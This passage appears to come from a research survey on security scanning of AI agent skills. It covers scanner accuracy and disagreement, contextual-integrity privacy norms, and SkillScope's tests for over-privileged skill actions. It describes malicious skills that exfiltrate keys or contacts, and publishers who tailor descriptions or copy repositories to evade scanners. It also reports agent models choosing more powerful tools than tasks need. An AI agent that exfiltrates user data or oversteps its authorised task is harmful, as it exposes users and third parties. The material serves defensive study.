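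The scanners also differ in the kinds of problem they flag. ClawHub's own review judged 206 of the skills malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Of the 25,504 skills that the review judged suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. This pattern makes sense if most of the malicious skills contained harmful files and most of the suspicious ones had excessive permissions or unclear descriptions. But a language model produces the review's verdicts and receives the scanners' results as part of its input, so the verdicts are not an independent check on the scanners.

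*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found similar disagreement in ClawHub's June data. A language-model scanner, static analysis and VirusTotal all returned results for 61,990 listings and disagreed on 23,702 of them (38%). The language-model scanner alone accounted for 15,874 of those disagreements. All three flagged only 446 listings.

Two scanners can flag the same skill for different problems, so in *Skill or Threat?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the contents of scanners' reports. They translated each scanner's categories into a common list of attack mechanisms, such as running code or abusing permissions, and counted each mechanism once per skill. Public reports from four scanners on 386 marketplace skills yielded 773 skill-mechanism pairs, of which 79.9% appeared in only one scanner's reports. The figure was 82.4% for three open-source scanners and 317 malicious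 skills.

Some of that disagreement is only in naming. For one malicious skill, Cisco's scanner reported a supply-chain attack and a tool called Caterpillar reported data exfiltration, but both findings referred to the same installation command. Other differences affect the advice a user receives. A skill called voice-message passes an access token to a script in a command. Snyk's scanner rated this as a high-severity credential risk and recommended blocking the skill. SkillSpector passed it with a medium-severity note about missing warnings, and two other scanners passed it without mentioning the token.

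Two scanners can find most of what a larger group reports. SkillSpector and Agent Trust Hub together supplied 91.5% of the marketplace pairs, and Cisco and Caterpillar supplied 94.2% of the pairs for malicious skills. These percentages are shares of what the scanners reported, which may include false alarms and excludes anything they all missed.

### How accurate scanners are

Measuring accuracy requires a trustworthy label for each skill, so Xiong and Zhang had people label them. They first narrowed the 61,990 listings to 276 whose files exactly matched an archived copy from March, so that the annotators and the scanners judged the same version. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of these, and none had flagged the other 154. They drew 180 cases from this pool, with at least one from every combination of scanner results.

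Two annotators with five and seven years' experience labelled all 180 independently, without access to the scanners' output, and then settled their differences by discussion. They chose "flag" for 69 cases and "do not flag" for 111. A flag meant a definite concern that deserved human review, which is much broader than malice. Access to sensitive data was not enough on its own if the skill's purpose, disclosure and safeguards looked adequate. Xiong and Zhang then weighted the cases so that the results represented the whole pool of 276:

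| Scanner | Precision | Sensitivity (recall) | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language-model scanner | 67.4% | 61.1% | 81.3% |
| Static analysis | 74.8% | 21.7% | 95.4% |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% | 25.1% | 84.5% |

Specificity is the share of acceptable skills that a scanner left unflagged, so the false-positive rate is 100% minus that figure. The sample is too small to rank the language-model scanner and static analysis by precision, since their margins of error overlap. But the language-model scanner had much higher recall, catching about three-fifths of the skills that deserved review, while static analysis and VirusTotal each caught a quarter or less. VirusTotal scored low partly because skills could deserve review for excessive permissions or poor disclosure, which antivirus engines are not designed to detect.

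Tests on deliberately malicious skills give a much wider range of results. In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 13 public datasets into a benchmark of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. They set aside three of the datasets, containing 839 malicious and 545 benign skills, to test detectors on unfamiliar material.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
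| Word-frequency classifier, trained on the other datasets | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.6% |

The word-frequency classifier had a false-positive rate of only 9.4% in an easier test, in which Wang and colleagues mixed all the datasets and split them at random. It had apparently learned what benign skills looked like in particular datasets, and it treated unfamiliar skills as malicious.

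The scores for Cisco and SkillSpector come from tests under unfavourable conditions. Wang and colleagues gave the scanners only each skill's main instruction file, so they had no separate scripts to analyse. They also switched off SkillSpector's language model and counted only Cisco's high and critical alerts. Truong-Le and colleagues, who scanned whole packages and counted alerts of any severity, measured a recall of 91% and a false-positive rate of 55% for Cisco's scanner. The same product can therefore appear to miss almost every malicious skill or to flag far too many harmless ones, depending on the settings and the test material, so a published accuracy figure means little without both.

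Reported results for newer scanners show a better balance between recall and false positives. On 556 cases from another benchmark, SkillTrustBench, Gandhi and colleagues measured 95.9% recall and a 4.2% false-positive rate for their own tool. A competing scanner, SkillSieve, flagged only 0.6% of the benign skills but caught just 55.4% of the bad ones. On the full set of 5,520 skills, the false-positive rate of Gandhi and colleagues' tool rose to 7.1%. These are good results, but Gandhi and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and Wang and colleagues' experience suggests that false alarms would increase on skills from unfamiliar sources.

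### What a flagged result tells a user

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose that a marketplace has 10,000 skills and 190 of them are malicious, which matches the 1.9% that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed. Suppose also that a scanner has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate:

- It flags 90% of the 190 malicious skills, which is 171 true alarms, and misses 19.
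- It flags 5% of the 9,810 benign skills, which is about 490 false alarms.

Of the roughly 661 flagged skills, 171 are malicious, so precision is about 26%. If the share of malicious skills were 0.16%, the figure from the larger study of two other marketplaces, the same scanner would flag about 14 malicious skills and 499 non-malicious ones, and precision would be about 3%.

The next table applies measured error rates to the same 10,000 skills. This assumes that the rates from each test would hold on a real marketplace, which is doubtful, but the table shows how much the choice of scanner and settings matters.

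| Scanner and test | True alarms | False alarms | Malicious share of flagged skills | Malicious share of unflagged skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example above | 171 | 490 | 26% | 0.2% |
| Gandhi and colleagues' scanner | 182 | 414 | 31% | 0.1% |
| SkillSieve, same test | 105 | 59 | 64% | 0.9% |
| Cisco, any alert (Truong-Le and colleagues) | 173 | 5,396 | 3% | 0.4% |
| Cisco, severe alerts and main file only (Wang and colleagues) | 5 | 108 | 4% | 1.9% |

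A flag is therefore usually a reason to inspect the skill more closely. In the example, it raises the chance that a skill is malicious from 1.9% to 26%, so a flagged skill is still more likely to be harmless. A marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would remove almost three legitimate skills for each malicious one.

A match with known malware also deserves much more weight than a warning that a skill sends data out. Koc and colleagues found that SkillSpector gave 2,192 skills a data-exfiltration advisory, and that ClawHub's review had judged 1,196 of them clean. The advisory appeared on 2.9% of clean skills and 3.9% of suspicious ones, so it barely distinguished between the two. For example, a skill called granola openly copies the user's meeting notes to local files using an existing login. The review judged it clean, but SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100.

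To judge a flag, a user needs to know which data the skill handles, where the data goes and whether the skill's description accounts for it. Scanner reports don't always include this information. Gao and colleagues examined 168 threat categories from scanners and security standards and found that 58.9% did not specify the harm an attack would cause. A user who sees the label "supply chain attack" learns how a problem might get in, but not whether it would steal a password or delete a file. The line of code or text that triggered the flag is often more useful than the label.

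### What a clean result tells a user

The reassurance a clean result gives depends mainly on the scanner's recall. In the example, a clean result lowers the chance that a skill is malicious from 1.9% to 0.2%. With the error rates that Wang and colleagues measured for Cisco's scanner, the chance stays at about 1.9%.

Real attackers can also test their skills against the scanners. Disguised skills have defeated static scanners both in research and on ClawHub, where Unit 42 found five malicious skills between February and May 2026 that scanning had not blocked. Recall is therefore probably lower against a careful attacker than on a benchmark of older attacks. Cisco warns that a scan without findings does not guarantee that a skill is secure, and OpenClaw gives ClawHub's users a similar warning.

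Clean results from several scanners are better than one, but less so than their number suggests. Gao and colleagues point out that scanners focused on the same mechanisms may also miss the same threats. A second pattern scanner with similar rules adds little to the first, whereas a signature check and a language model cover different material. Even different kinds of scanners leave gaps when combined. In Xiong and Zhang's sample, annotators judged that a weighted 24% of the skills that none of the three scanners had flagged still deserved human review. Most of these may not be malicious, since the annotators' standard was much broader than malice.

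A clean result doesn't cover later changes to a skill or account for the user's task. The scanner has no user request to compare with the skill's behaviour, so it can correctly pass a skill that will later send more data than a task needs. Image-lab, for example, has to upload a photograph so the outside provider can edit it. If the user asked only for the photograph's dimensions, that upload would be unnecessary, even though the skill's files would be the same.

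## Judging a transfer by the skill's purpose, the recipient and the publisher

A scanner can establish that a skill sends an API key to an outside server, but judging whether the key should go there requires a standard. One such standard is contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that anyone who gathers or passes on information should follow the norms of the setting in which they do it. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, describes it as possibly the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

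### The five parameters of contextual integrity

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, where a flow is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of its context. She rejects definitions that equate privacy with secrecy and so count every transfer of data as a loss. Tenants tell building owners about their finances, and taxpayers report their earnings to the government, without any loss of privacy. But a friend who repeats the details of someone's troubled marriage violates a norm, even though that person told the friend willingly. The theory suits skills because many of them have to send data somewhere to be useful.

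A norm in this sense can be a law or an unwritten custom, and it can differ between cultures and change over time. To check a flow against a norm, Nissenbaum argues, one has to specify five parameters:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes from sender to recipient, such as confidentiality

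Leaving out one parameter of an information flow can hide a change that matters. Nissenbaum argues that street cameras change the transmission principle, because a pedestrian can see a passer-by looking but can't see who is watching through a camera. She is replying to defenders of the cameras, who sometimes argue that people in public are visible to any passer-by anyway.

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, translated parts of the theory into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Their norms describe which transfers are allowed (positive norms) and which are not (negative norms). Many privacy rules depend on the order of events. For example, COPPA, the American law on children's privacy online, generally requires a website to get a parent's consent before it collects a young child's data. Barth and colleagues expressed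 many of the privacy provisions in COPPA and in two other American laws, on health and financial data, and showed that standard procedures can check whether a system complies.

A scanner could use a much simpler version. It would accept a data flow only if at least one positive norm permits the flow and no negative norm forbids it. This check is easy to compute, but someone must first write the norms. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) points out that Barth and colleagues' framework takes them as input.

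### A constructed example: three transfers by a weather skill

Suppose a weather skill fetches forecasts from a commercial weather service, which has issued the user an API key. This example is unrelated to the real skill weather-data-fetcher. The skill's script sends the key to the weather service, then the user's contacts to the same service, and then the key to an unrelated domain.

| | Key to the weather service | Contacts to the weather service | Key to an unrelated domain |
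| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | The script, acting for the user | The script, acting for the user | The script, acting for the user |
| Recipient | The service that issued the key | The service that issued the key | A stranger |
| Subject | The user, as account holder | The user's friends and colleagues | The user, as account holder |
| Type of information | Credential | Names, phone numbers, email addresses | Credential |
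| Transmission principle | In confidence, to identify the account | None that a forecast requires | None; the key was meant to stay secret |
| Appropriate? | Yes | No | No |

Sending the contacts is over-exposure. It also reveals information about other people, who gave their details to the user and may never have heard of the weather service. The third transfer is exfiltration, and whoever controls the unrelated domain could now make requests at the user's expense.

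A scanner that considered only the type of information would treat the first and third transfers alike, because both send the same key, and one that considered only the recipient would treat the first and second alike. A scanner that correctly identified the sender, recipient, subject and type could still miss a problem with the transmission principle. The skill has to send the user's town to get a forecast, and the request looks the same whether the service then discards the town or sells it to advertisers. Inspecting the skill's files can't reveal which the service does, but reading the service's terms might.

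The type of information can also be hard to specify. Nissenbaum (2019) warns that raw data such as GPS coordinates can escape privacy norms entirely because they seem to have no meaning on their own. A scanner might reasonably accept that a weather skill needs "coordinates" for a forecast, even though the name of the town would be enough. If the skill sends precise coordinates every morning, the service can probably work out where the user lives.

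### Comparing what a skill claims with what it does

Before installation, a scanner can use the skill's declared purpose as a substitute for the context in which someone will use it:

1. It extracts what the skill claims, from the name, the description, and any credentials and permissions the skill declares.
2. It extracts what the skill does, from the instructions and the code, including what data the skill reads and where it sends that data.
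3. It looks for a claim that would explain each action.
4. It flags the actions that remain unexplained.

Let *O* be the actions the scanner observes, and let *E* be the actions a reasonable reader would expect from the skill's claims. The scanner flags *O* \ *E*. *E* is usually larger than the set of actions the skill explicitly declares. For example, few descriptions of weather skills mention opening a network connection, but anyone would expect it. Deciding what belongs in *E* takes judgement and some knowledge of the world, so scanners generally use a language model for it. In the weather example, *E* would include sending the key and the town to the weather service, but nothing involving the contacts or the unrelated domain.

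OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), the documentation for ClawHub's scanning software, includes sample output for csv-summarizer, a deliberately malicious skill published by the security company Trail of Bits. The skill's stated purpose is to summarise a spreadsheet file, but it also prints every environment variable. That purpose explains why the script reads the file, but not why it prints the environment variables, which may contain keys. In the sample output, Cisco's scanner rates the skill safe with no findings, while SkillSpector advises caution and reports a high-severity issue in the script.

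According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawHub's own review mainly checks for coherence, meaning that a skill's name, summary, metadata, requested access and contents match what users would reasonably expect. It allows powerful access if that access is expected, disclosed and proportionate. In the version documented in July 2026, the software first ran SkillSpector and a static pattern scanner. It then copied the skill, the scanners' reports and the metadata into a temporary folder, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 inspected them and wrote a verdict in a fixed format. OpenClaw has since added a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent.

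In early 2026, the smaller model GPT-5-mini reviewed two skills that inventory the user's installed skills and send information about them to an outside security service. A simple exfiltration rule might well flag both. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) records a benign verdict for one of them, clawnedhub, which needs a key for the service, uploads metadata when it synchronises, and uploads file contents only if the user explicitly runs a scan. The *ClawScan security* page for the other skill records a verdict of suspicious. GPT-5-mini found that the transfers matched the stated purpose, but it flagged silent scheduled scans, files that the skill saved without declaring them, and an unexplained method of signing in to the service. The verdicts differed because of disclosure rather than the kind of data or recipient.

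Incoherence can also be a sign of poor documentation. ClawHub raised concerns about a skill for evaluating prompts because its instructions ran a program with Node, a common tool for running JavaScript, and used commercial language models. The skill's metadata listed neither Node nor any keys for the models, and the package included no way to install the program. ClawHub warned that the skill might be incomplete as well as unsafe.

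Evidence on how often these judgements are right is limited. In the snapshot that Koc and colleagues studied, the review marked 87.1% of its verdicts as high-confidence, but that figure doesn't measure how often the confidence was justified. In Xiong and Zhang's comparison with human labels, the language-model scanner missed about two-fifths of the skills that deserved review.

### A skill that sends its own key to its own service

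The comparison is most clearly useful for false alarms like image-lab's, where a skill sends a service's key to that service. The maintainers of *Scientific Agent Skills* run Cisco's scanner on their whole library every week. The 24 August report contains 988 findings, and most of the critical ones come from three rules that this pattern triggers.

The critical findings concern 11 skills, 8 of which name a credential in their own header. That declaration could have helped explain the alerts, but the three rules don't use it. The maintainers had earlier reviewed all 33 critical findings from a July scan and concluded that none was a real problem. They were judging their own library, so an outside check would be stronger evidence.

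Switching off every exfiltration rule would still be a mistake. A fourth rule with "exfiltration" in its name produced at least one finding that the maintainers accepted as genuine and fixed. The three problematic rules would flag both the first and the third transfer in the weather example. A better rule would extract the destination and check whether it belongs to the service that issued the key, which would clear the first transfer and still flag the third. The scanner would need a reliable record of each service's addresses, preferably from the service's own documentation, because the skill's publisher can put any name on a key.

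### When the publisher writes the description to fit

The main objection to comparing purpose with behaviour is that the same person usually writes both. Suppose the weather skill's publisher adds a sentence to its description about sharing forecasts with friends. The contact upload now has an explanation and moves into *E*, so the scanner no longer flags it, even though the data and the recipient haven't changed.

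In May 2026, OpenClaw listed optional publisher notes about unusual behaviour among the inputs to its ClawHub audit, and the current documentation still lists context from the publisher as an input. Honest developers need a way to explain an unusual feature, but a dishonest publisher can use the same notes to give a false reason.

The objection applies mostly to deliberate theft. A developer who leaves a debug line in a script has no reason to write a description that covers it, and most of the leaking skills that Chen and colleagues found resulted from carelessness rather than malice. A thief who mentions contacts in the description also risks making users suspicious, since they may wonder why a weather skill needs them. The description cannot change who controls the receiving address, so a scanner can still check that.

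Coherence also doesn't show whether the recipient can be trusted with the data. OpenClaw's *Security audit* of a skill for the design program Figma found it coherent and not malicious. But the skill requires users to install, and permanently allow, a plugin from a third party called ClawLink, which gets broad access to their Figma data and can make changes. The audit advises people to install the skill only if they trust ClawLink with their files. To decide that, they need information about ClawLink itself, in addition to an honest description of the skill.

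### Evidence from outside the package

One reply to the objection is to use evidence that the publisher cannot produce simply by editing the description. The largest test of this idea is the ecosystem survey that *Scientific Agent Skills* cites in support of checking scanner alerts. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 distinct skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub, the main site on which programmers share code. Most skills outside ClawHub come from GitHub repositories, which often also hold a larger software project. The team wanted to know whether that surrounding project could explain what scanners had flagged:

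1. They selected skills that Cisco's scanner had flagged as high or critical and that a language model, GPT-5.3, had also scored as risky. Counting each skill together with its repository, this gave 8,153 pairs. They excluded ClawHub's skills, which have no GitHub repository attached.
2. They drew 3,000 pairs at random and managed to download the repositories for 2,887.
3. A language model compared each skill with excerpts from the repository's documentation and code. It assessed whether they concerned the same subject, whether the code was similar, and whether the repository itself looked malicious.
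4. The team combined this assessment (70% of the score) with the repository's age, size, activity and popularity (30%).

Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious. About 72% of the skills matched the subject of their repository at least moderately. The check costs roughly one US cent per skill, so marketplaces could afford to run it regularly.

The result is good evidence that most severe alerts on these marketplaces are false alarms, but 0.52% shouldn't be read as the share of flagged skills that are harmful. It counts only the 15 cases in which the skill matched its repository and the repository itself looked suspicious. Another 121 pairs (4.2%) scored below 40 out of 100, which indicates that the repository is new or obscure, or does little to explain the skill. Comparing purpose with behaviour is meant to catch such poor explanations. A harmful skill in an otherwise ordinary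 repository could also pass.

Two researchers manually checked a sample of 20 flagged repositories, of which 18 were still available, and judged all 18 benign. If 10% of the flagged repositories were bad, a random sample of 18 would still contain no bad ones about 15% of the time (0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.15). The check therefore supports the claim that most flagged repositories are harmless, but it is far too small to confirm a figure as low as 0.52%.

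Publishers can also fabricate a repository, as Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge. The theft campaign of July 2026 is a hard case for their method because the attacker had copied an entire real project, so the skills would have fitted the surrounding code very well. A marketplace could have checked the publisher's account and looked for a link to the skill on the real project's website. Such a link would have been stronger evidence of authenticity than anything in the copied repository.

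Reputation is a weaker kind of outside evidence. Holzbauer and colleagues compared the repositories of flagged skills with 1,500 randomly chosen ones and found no clear difference in age, activity or popularity. ClawHub listings often have no reputation to examine, because 77.86% of those in Xiong and Zhang's June snapshot had neither a star nor a comment. An outsider could also take over a repository that has a good reputation. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose marketplace listings pointed to seven abandoned repositories vulnerable to this, and one of these skills had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent takeovers and notified the marketplaces.

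### Norms the publisher does not set

The other reply is to judge some transfers by rules that apply regardless of the skill's description. This is closer to the original theory of contextual integrity than a coherence check is. Nissenbaum (2019) contrasts the theory with "notice and choice", the approach behind most website privacy policies, under which a company may do almost anything with people's data if it notifies them and lets them refuse. A scanner that accepts every disclosed transfer applies notice and choice, even if its designers started from contextual integrity.

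In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that notice and consent wrongly assumes people can understand all the relevant facts when they agree. She proposes that norms specific to each context should limit what websites collect, with whom they share it, and on what conditions. A marketplace could apply this to skills with a rule that weather services do not receive contacts. The publisher's sentence about sharing forecasts would then not change the verdict unless the marketplace granted an exception.

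Someone still has to decide what the norms are. Barth and colleagues took theirs from legislation, but no law covers most of what skills do. *Privacy Conductor* describes later research based on surveys, in which people judge short scenarios. For example, a researcher could ask whether a weather service should receive the user's town, then change the town to the user's contacts, then change the recipient, and see which change makes people object. What users would "reasonably expect", which is ClawHub's standard, is also outside the publisher's control. But in practice a language model has to estimate those expectations while reading the publisher's own text, so survey results would be a useful check on its estimates.

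Norms are also hardest to establish for the kind of work agents do. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent may act in many contexts at once and turn one instruction into actions across several services, so the relevant norms may be hard to identify in advance. A request to arrange a business trip could involve the user's calendar, their employer's travel system and an airline, each with its own norms about who may know what. Researchers disagree about whether this calls for revising, extending or replacing contextual integrity.

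Researchers at Google have tried to keep the theory's central idea while making its rules more specific. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) give the example of deleting an email. Whether this is acceptable depends on the email's contents, whether the goal is to clear out rubbish or erase something sensitive, and whether the account is for work or personal use. They argue that hand-written policies were tolerable for software that acted in only a few contexts, but agents act in many. Bagdasarian and colleagues discuss the wider problem in a 2026 Google report, *Open and emergent problems in agentic privacy and security: A contextual angle*. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which cites the report, applies contextual integrity while an agent is planning its actions, when the user's request is also available as evidence.

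## Judging a transfer by what the user's task needs

The deep-work skill, which draws a heat map of a user's work sessions, also directs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram recipient and to collect details about the computer. If a user asks, "show my deep work graph for the last 7 days", the agent only has to read local records, compute the report and display it, so nothing needs to leave the machine. If the user instead asks the agent to send the report to a colleague on Telegram, the task requires sending it, even though the skill's files are the same.

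A single verdict on the whole skill cannot be right for both requests. If a marketplace blocks deep-work, users lose a working tracker and a sharing feature that some may want, but if it approves the skill, it exposes the data of anyone who only wanted a graph on screen. Comparing the skill's behaviour with its declared purpose works a little better, because deep-work is supposed to track sessions locally, but the publisher can rewrite the description to match the behaviour.

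The user's request is a better standard because a publisher has less control over it. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about data minimisation, the principle that organisations should collect, use and share only the personal data they need. Companies tend to define their purposes broadly, for example as "improving services", so almost any data can seem necessary. Tying the principle to the task the user authorised would close that loophole, but someone would then have to work out what data the task requires from the user's description in ordinary language. Kochar and colleagues call this the semantic boundary problem.

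*Beyond Maliciousness* describes studies of Android apps, browser extensions and Alexa skills that compared the permissions developers declared with what the software did. Agent skills are harder to check this way because they have no comparable vocabulary of permissions.

### When an action is over-privileged

SkillScope, the tool built by Wu and colleagues, judges one action under one request. Let σ be the skill, *p* the user's request and *a* an action that the agent carried out. The action is over-privileged if

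¬Auth*ₚ*(*a*) ∨ Unnec*σ*(*a*, *p*)

where

Unnec*σ*(*a*, *p*) = CorePres*ₚ* ∧ GoalSat*ₚ*

An action is over-privileged if the user's request does not authorise it or if the task does not need it. The rule covers only actions with potentially serious effects, such as reading sensitive data, sending data out, running commands or making lasting changes. Auth*ₚ*(*a*) is true if the request authorises the action, including its data source, destination and side effects. To check whether the task needs the action, a tester removes it, leaves the rest of the skill unchanged and runs the task again. CorePres*ₚ* is true if the new run keeps the core task flow and the side effects that the request calls for, and GoalSat*ₚ* is true if the new run still achieves the user's goal. If both are true, the action is unnecessary.

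When the user asks deep-work for a graph, the Telegram message fails the test because the request doesn't authorise it and the task can be done without it. The message would pass if the user asked for the report to go to Telegram, since the request would then authorise it and the task would fail without it. Collecting the computer's network settings is over-privileged in both cases.

The rule is strict because it joins its two conditions with "or". Suppose a user lets the agent use anything in a project folder, and a skill uploads the whole folder for a task that needs one file. The user authorised the access, but the rule still flags the unneeded upload. It would also flag some harmless precautions, such as saving a backup before editing a file, because the backup is a lasting change and the edit would succeed without it. Removing actions one at a time can also mislead. If a skill reads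 the same records from two places, each read looks unnecessary because the other is still there.

The opposite case, an action that the task needs but the user never mentioned, is harder. Image-lab, the photo-editing skill, can't brighten a photograph without uploading it to an outside provider. A user who asks for a brighter photograph may not mention an upload, so the verdict depends on how much permission a short request implies. A strict judge would flag image-lab on almost every use, and a lenient one would accept transfers that many users don't expect. The formula leaves this to whoever evaluates Auth*ₚ*(*a*). (Contextual integrity suggests one way to decide, which is to look at what people normally expect in that setting.)

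### How SkillScope tests an action

SkillScope applies the definition in six steps:

1. It links the steps in the skill's instructions and code into a graph, along with the conditions that control them. In deep-work, a path might run from reading the records, through building the report, to sending it.
2. A language model compares each action with the skill's declared purpose. It keeps as candidates the actions that look excessive and those whose status depends on the request.
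3. SkillScope finds the paths that reach each candidate, and a model writes a plausible user request for each path. If a task needs a file or a code repository, SkillScope creates a small artificial one.
4. It runs each request twice in an isolated environment, once with the candidate action and once without it. If the action is an instruction, SkillScope deletes that step. If it is part of a script, SkillScope can make the relevant function return immediately, so that the surrounding code still works.
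5. A model judges whether the request authorised the action, and whether the second run preserved the core task flow and met the user's goal. The two outputs don't have to be identical.
6. SkillScope rewrites the skill to place a condition before each over-privileged action, so that the agent should take the action only when a request calls for it.

Step 2 is designed to keep more candidates than necessary. In tests, it retained 281 of 289 over-privileged actions, along with 129 acceptable ones that the later steps had to clear. The whole process, including the rewriting, used about 47,000 tokens per skill. A marketplace could run it once per skill version and store the result.

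### Results on test skills and in marketplaces

Wu and colleagues labelled 200 skills by hand, half of them over-privileged. SkillScope caught 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the others, for an F1 of 94.53%. MalSkills, the best existing tool, caught 86 and wrongly flagged 12, for an F1 of 86.87%. Much of SkillScope's lead comes from running the tasks. When the team replaced the paired runs with a model that judged necessity without seeing any run, F1 fell to 79.22%, below MalSkills.

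The comparison somewhat favours SkillScope, because the team labelled the skills using SkillScope's definition, while the other tools mainly look for malice. The score is good evidence that SkillScope applies its definition accurately, but not that users would object to the same actions, because the team did not ask them.

The team then ran SkillScope on 68,312 marketplace skills. It found candidate actions in 8,328 of them and confirmed over-privileged behaviour in 6,590 (9.6%). In 5,092 of the confirmed cases, the problem was only in the instructions, so a scanner that traced data only through scripts would have missed more than three-quarters of them.

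Of the 6,590 skills, 2,961 over-collected data and 3,629 ran commands, queries or other operations that the task did not need. Over-collection includes data that was read but never sent, and the study counts each skill under only one heading. The 2,961 is therefore not a count of skills that exfiltrate data.

Human reviewers checked 300 of the flagged skills and confirmed an estimated 94% of SkillScope's findings. That is surprisingly high given the earlier test, in which SkillScope wrongly flagged 6% of acceptable skills. At that test's error rates, it would have wrongly flagged about 3,900 skills in the survey, and only about 40% of its findings would have been correct.

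The discrepancy has at least two plausible causes. Marketplace skills may be simpler than the test skills and so give SkillScope fewer chances to make errors. It extracted about 1.1 distinct actions per skill in the survey, compared with 10.6 in the test set, although the survey may have merged identical actions. The reviewers also saw SkillScope's explanation of each finding, which may have inclined them to agree with it. The true share of over-privileged skills could be close to the reported 9.6%, or as low as about 4%.

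### Placing a condition before the action

Wu and colleagues illustrate the repair with four requests about deep-work reports. Two ask for a report or heat map locally, and two ask to send the report to someone on Telegram. SkillScope groups the requests by whether they call for sending, then derives a condition for sending the message: the user must explicitly ask to send or synchronise something, the item must be the report, and the destination must be Telegram. If any of these is missing, the agent is supposed to skip the message and continue with the task.

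The team repaired the 95 skills that SkillScope had correctly detected and reran the same tasks. Before the repair, the tests triggered 472 over-privileged actions, counting an action once for each request that triggered it. Afterwards they triggered 54, a reduction of 88.56%. The repaired skills still completed all 249 legitimate tasks. When the team deleted the flagged actions instead, only 144 of those tasks succeeded, because many of the actions were legitimate for some requests.

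SkillScope writes the condition into SKILL.md in ordinary language, so the repair works only if the agent's model notices the condition and interprets it correctly. In some of the remaining failures, the model did not apply the condition because of the surrounding instructions. The deep-work condition also names Telegram but not the account. If a user asked to send the report to Alex, the condition would be met even if the skill sent the report to an address the publisher had configured. The condition should compare the actual recipient with the one the user named. If the publisher is found to be stealing data, removing the skill is safer than repairing it.

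### How far to trust the model judges

SkillScope's verdicts depend on the model that reads the two runs. Wu and colleagues tested four models on 737 labelled cases, each pairing one action with one request. The percentages below were calculated from their counts.

| Judge | Over-privileged cases caught | Acceptable cases wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 (SkillScope's default) | 93.1% | 14.3% |
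| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.0% | 22.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.2% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.4% | 30.4% |

All four models applied the same definition, yet the weakest wrongly flagged three times as many acceptable cases as the strictest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed some over-privileged actions because it tended not to count the task as completed when the second run differed in wording or minor details. None of these models is current, and newer ones may well do better, but a marketplace that changed its judge would probably flag different skills.

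Deciding whether a run preserved the core task flow is probably the hardest part. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, compared model judges with human labels on 200 cases. The judges' labels closely matched the human ones on narrow checks, such as which files an agent had read. The judges struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through long logs. SkillScope makes this judgment easier by giving its judge short, ordered summaries of the two runs.

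Chance can also distort the result, because an agent given the same request twice may act differently. If the run without the Telegram message happens to fail for an unrelated reason, the judge may conclude that the message was necessary. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) addresses a similar problem in testing whether changing one action would have rescued a failed task. It restores the state just before that action, then lets the agent continue five times with the replacement and five times with the original. The effect of the change is the difference between the two success rates. Repeating both the original and modified runs would make SkillScope's comparison more reliable, but would require more computation.

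### How far to trust the generated tasks

SkillScope can judge an action only under the requests it has tried. Its generated requests triggered 249 of the 261 paths that annotators had identified in the test skills, a recall of 95%. Recall fell to 76% when the team generated requests from the skill's description alone instead of from the graph. Ready-made tasks would probably miss a lot too. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) found that the tasks in one popular benchmark exercised only 39% to 46% of the behaviours that skills' instructions prescribed.

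Covering every path does not cover every request. "Get the report ready for Alex" and "send Alex the report" might lead an agent down the same path, but only the second clearly authorises sending. If a model writes a request to reach a sending step, the request may include an explicit instruction to send, which would make the action look legitimate. The graph also omits anything that isn't in the skill's files, and artificial test files are a poor substitute for a service that requires a login.

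A test that never reaches the suspicious behaviour shouldn't count as a pass. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that reports such a case as "unresolved". The scanner runs each task with and without the skill, then judges the difference against the skill's advertised function. On one benchmark it caught 96.1% of harmful skills and wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless ones. Removing the whole skill is a good way to separate what the skill causes from what the agent would have done anyway. But it would remove deep-work's graph along with the Telegram message, so the comparison alone couldn't show whether the graph needed the message. SkillScope can show this because it removes a single action.

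### Over-exposure in whole agents

Some over-privileged actions come from the agent's own model. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a request, a skill and a list of tools, some of which were more powerful than the task required. The models chose tools beyond the necessary set in 44% to 61% of cases, without any attack or malicious skill.

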